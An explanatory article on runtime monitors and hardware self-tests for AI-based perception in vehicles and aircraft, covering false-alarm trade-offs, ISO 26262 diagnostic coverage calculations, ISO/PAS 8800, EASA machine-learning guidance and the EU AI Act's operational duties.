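The F-16 system's designers took false alarms seriously. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can switch it off. In a study of pilots' reactions, one pilot said that a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore made it wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment for recovery.

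Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm every 85 hours, and a dangerous fault occurs once every 10,000 hours. There are then about 118 false alarms for each real one, so stopping at every alarm makes sense only if a real fault would do at least 118 times as much harm as a needless stop. If false flags come in bursts and cause 110 alarms an hour, the ratio rises to more than a million.

A parked robot meets the first condition easily. A false alarm delays a delivery by a few minutes, while a real fault might make the robot drive into somebody, so it should not start until it has passed its tests. An aircraft that switched off its flight control at every alarm would fail the condition, because a needless shutdown could be as deadly as the fault.

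The right response to a failed check also depends on where the system operates. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that fails and falls to the ground about once in a thousand hours. The drone itself isn't safe, but the operation may be if it flies only over unpopulated areas. Cutting the motors after an alarm might be acceptable there. Over a crowd, the same drone would need a fallback that can still fly it to an empty field.

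## What standards and law require during operation

No standard or law described here requires a car maker to use an image test library or a monitor such as TERMon. The standards require evidence that a system stays safe when something goes wrong, but mostly let engineers choose the checks. The standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract makes them compulsory. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet and will apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly.

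### Self-tests under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It grades safety goals from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. The hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), requires engineers to specify the hardware or software mechanisms that detect or control failures, along with properties such as the timing of a watchdog. Engineers may use methods other than those the standard recommends if they justify the choice.

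An executive at the test equipment maker Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that ISO 26262 requires regular self-tests throughout a car's life. The standard's hardware part is less specific. For example, two processor cores that run the same instructions and constantly compare results could provide much of the necessary protection without a periodic test.

Engineers have to show how much of the risk their mechanisms cover. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's failure rate that the mechanisms detect or control. It differs from fault coverage, which counts every listed fault equally, because parts that fail more often weigh more. For the hardware as a whole, engineers calculate the single-point fault metric:

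$$\text{SPFM}=1-\frac{\lambda_{\text{uncovered}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{total}}$ is the failure rate of all safety-related hardware, and $\lambda_{\text{uncovered}}$ is the rate of faults that can cause a hazard on their own and that no mechanism catches. Pratas, Dedes and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of ISO26262 Compliant Self Test Library*, give the targets from the 2011 edition as 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. ISO says the 2018 edition updated target values, so engineers should check the current figures.

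A hypothetical vision processor tests its multipliers with the image test library by Ruospo and colleagues. In this example, all multiplier faults are equally likely, and every fault the library does not cover is dangerous.

| Part | Failures per billion hours | Covered | Uncovered failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | 40 | 94.74% | 2.1 |
| Memory | 40 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Control logic | 20 | 90% | 2.0 |
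| Whole processor | 100 | 95.5% | 4.5 |

The processor meets the 2011 target for ASIL B but not the one for ASIL C. Without checks on the control logic, the metric would drop to 77.5% and the processor would miss both targets, even though the image test library would work as well as before.

A mechanism that can't meet the fault-tolerant time interval doesn't count toward the metric, however many faults it finds. In the earlier camera example, a test after every image was fast enough. Switching to one test a second, which is too slow, would raise the uncovered rate of the multipliers from 2.1 to 40 and reduce the metric to 57.6%.

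The standard allows more time to find latent faults, which do no harm until a second fault occurs. For example, a broken error-correction circuit does no harm until a bit flips in the memory it protects. For ASIL C and D, engineers may set the detection interval to one cycle from power-up to power-down if the safety concept specifies no other value. A start-up test can therefore be frequent enough for the error-correction circuit but far too infrequent for a multiplier.

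ISO lists the 2018 edition as published but due for revision. The draft of the next edition, also titled *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, entered a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. For example, it does not cover a camera network's failure to detect a pedestrian when the hardware is working correctly. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) explain in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* that ISO 21448 deals with perception failures and unknown unsafe scenarios, and ISO/SAE 21434 deals with cybersecurity.

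ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers random hardware errors as well as wrong outputs from a system working as designed. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk, because AI has too many uses in vehicles and the technology changes too fast. Instead, for each project, developers must build an assurance argument, a structured case that links the claim of safety to evidence.

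One chapter covers measures during operation, including technical safety measures, data from the field, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and approval of retrained models. Developers therefore have to maintain the argument. For example, if a car maker argued that its network would rarely be used in snow and then started selling the car in Norway, it would have to revisit the argument even if the software had not changed.

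The guidance also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A learned monitor, such as the decision tree by Torfah and colleagues, would therefore need its own evidence. A fixed rule about braking distance would not raise the same questions about training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. ISO marks the first edition as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, with Part 1 on definitions and Part 2 on general requirements. Both are at an early stage, so engineers can't rely on them yet.

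### Guidance for other industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety across industries. Its text is available in an identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it describes risks and possible methods but sets no requirements. Its topics include random hardware failures, monitoring, and a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in use gradually drifts from the behaviour that engineers tested.

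The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be stricter. The German standards body lists the first part, on requirements, as a project titled *Artificial intelligence*. Companies are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples, and the comment period for a draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

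### Aviation objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The guidance sets objectives for companies that apply for approval, but it is not law. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications.

He and Schumann list some of the 2021 objectives. An applicant has to assess the safety of the whole system, measure the network's performance on test data and give quantified guarantees of how well it will handle new data. If the applicant decides that the evidence is insufficient, they have to add safety risk mitigation. He and Schumann propose a runtime monitor that can switch to a fallback, as in their centreline tracker.

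The 2024 guidance deals more directly with live inputs. Its objectives require monitoring both the operational design domain and out-of-distribution inputs, according to *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The guidance also distinguishes the conditions for the aircraft from the narrower ones for the network.

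Torens and colleagues applied this to a drone that stood in for an air taxi. Its network looked for people on the landing site, and the landing had to be aborted if it found any. (Puppets played the people.)

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

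At 70 metres, the drone could still fly safely, but people would appear smaller in the image than the network was designed for. The monitor also compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images. The researchers set the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. An applicant can therefore meet an objective to monitor the domain even if the limits are too wide, unless a reviewer examines the reasons for them.

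### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so its duties are legally binding. For high-risk systems, the main ones during operation are:

- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must perform consistently at an appropriate level throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, for which the Act mentions redundancy and backup plans. It must also resist attacks, including adversarial examples where relevant.
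- **Logging (Articles 12 and 19).** The system must record events automatically so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies.

The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and organisations that use the system must monitor it. The Act sets no test interval and no minimum for accuracy or fault coverage.

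The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

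The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The network in a city's roadside cameras could therefore come under Article 15 directly if the cameras control traffic lights, while the same network in a car would not.

### What one self-test would prove

If the hypothetical vision processor runs its self-test after every image, the car maker can present the fault list, the coverage calculation, the measured delay and a demonstration that the car responds correctly to a failed test. This is strong evidence under ISO 26262 about one group of hardware faults.

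After release, engineers can also use the test results to check the assumed failure rate. If 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year, the fleet runs for 30 million hours in that time. At the assumed rate of 100 processor failures per billion hours, the car maker should expect about three failures a year. Thirty confirmed failures in a year would show that the assumed rate was far too low, and engineers can address that finding under ISO/PAS 8800's chapter on operation.

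To show that the network recognises a person in a wheelchair who is carrying a large umbrella, the car maker would still need scenario tests, road data and perhaps a monitor for unusual inputs, even after 30 million hours without a failed test.

| Text | What the self-test supplies | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Diagnostic coverage of the tested circuits, with timing | Coverage of other circuits; brief faults between tests |
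| ISO/PAS 8800 | Hardware evidence and field data for the assurance argument | Correct perception of unusual scenes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | An example of a measure against hardware failures | Compliance, because the report sets no requirements |
| EASA guidance, if the processor flies in a drone | Part of the system safety assessment | That live images lie within the network's limits |
| AI Act, if the processor controls traffic lights | Evidence of resilience to faults; results to log | Accuracy; resistance to adversarial examples |

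Software updates weaken even the hardware evidence. Andreasyan and colleagues point out that updates sent to cars create recurring work, including repeating validation and producing new evidence. For this self-test, that work includes recalculating coverage whenever the weights change.

### Fixed numbers or open requirements

Fixed numerical requirements would let buyers and authorities compare products. If every vision processor had to detect 95% of the same faults within 100 milliseconds, a supplier couldn't replace a weak result with a persuasive argument. Small companies would also know when they had done enough, which matters because practitioners complain that existing standards give them too little guidance. Semiconductor Engineering reports that car makers themselves certify how they handle in-system tests, without an official body to review them. (In the EU, a new type of vehicle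 does need an authority's approval.)

Coverage figures are comparable only if engineers calculate them the same way. Pratas and colleagues, who developed self-tests for MIPS processors, explain that the developer chooses where in the circuit to look for a fault's effects, and that this choice greatly changes the coverage figure. An optimistic method counts a fault as detected as soon as it alters the register that holds the test's signature, while a more realistic one counts it only once the test has reported an error.

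How untestable faults are counted can matter as much. Leaving out the 3.89% of multiplier faults that were untestable raises the image test library's coverage from 94.74% to about 98.6%, which would move the multipliers from below the old ASIL C target to above it without any change to the test or the chip.

Open requirements have the advantage that fixed ones can preserve outdated methods. A rule written around stuck-at faults would encourage engineers to test for those faults, although ByteDance's defective GPUs suggest that some real defects behave differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers can adopt a better test as soon as they can justify it. But somebody has to judge the justification, and a company under pressure to release a car may accept its own too easily.

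ISO 26262 sets targets for hardware metrics but leaves the choice of tests open. This works fairly well for circuits, because engineers can list the parts and estimate how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a camera may see, so a rule that a network must handle 99% of unusual scenes would mean little until people agreed on which scenes to count. A technical report on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which the German standards body lists as a project begun in June 2026, could help with that. A useful rule is already possible for hardware self-tests. Suppliers could still choose their tests but would have to publish the fault list, the point of observation, the untestable faults and the detection delay along with the coverage figure.
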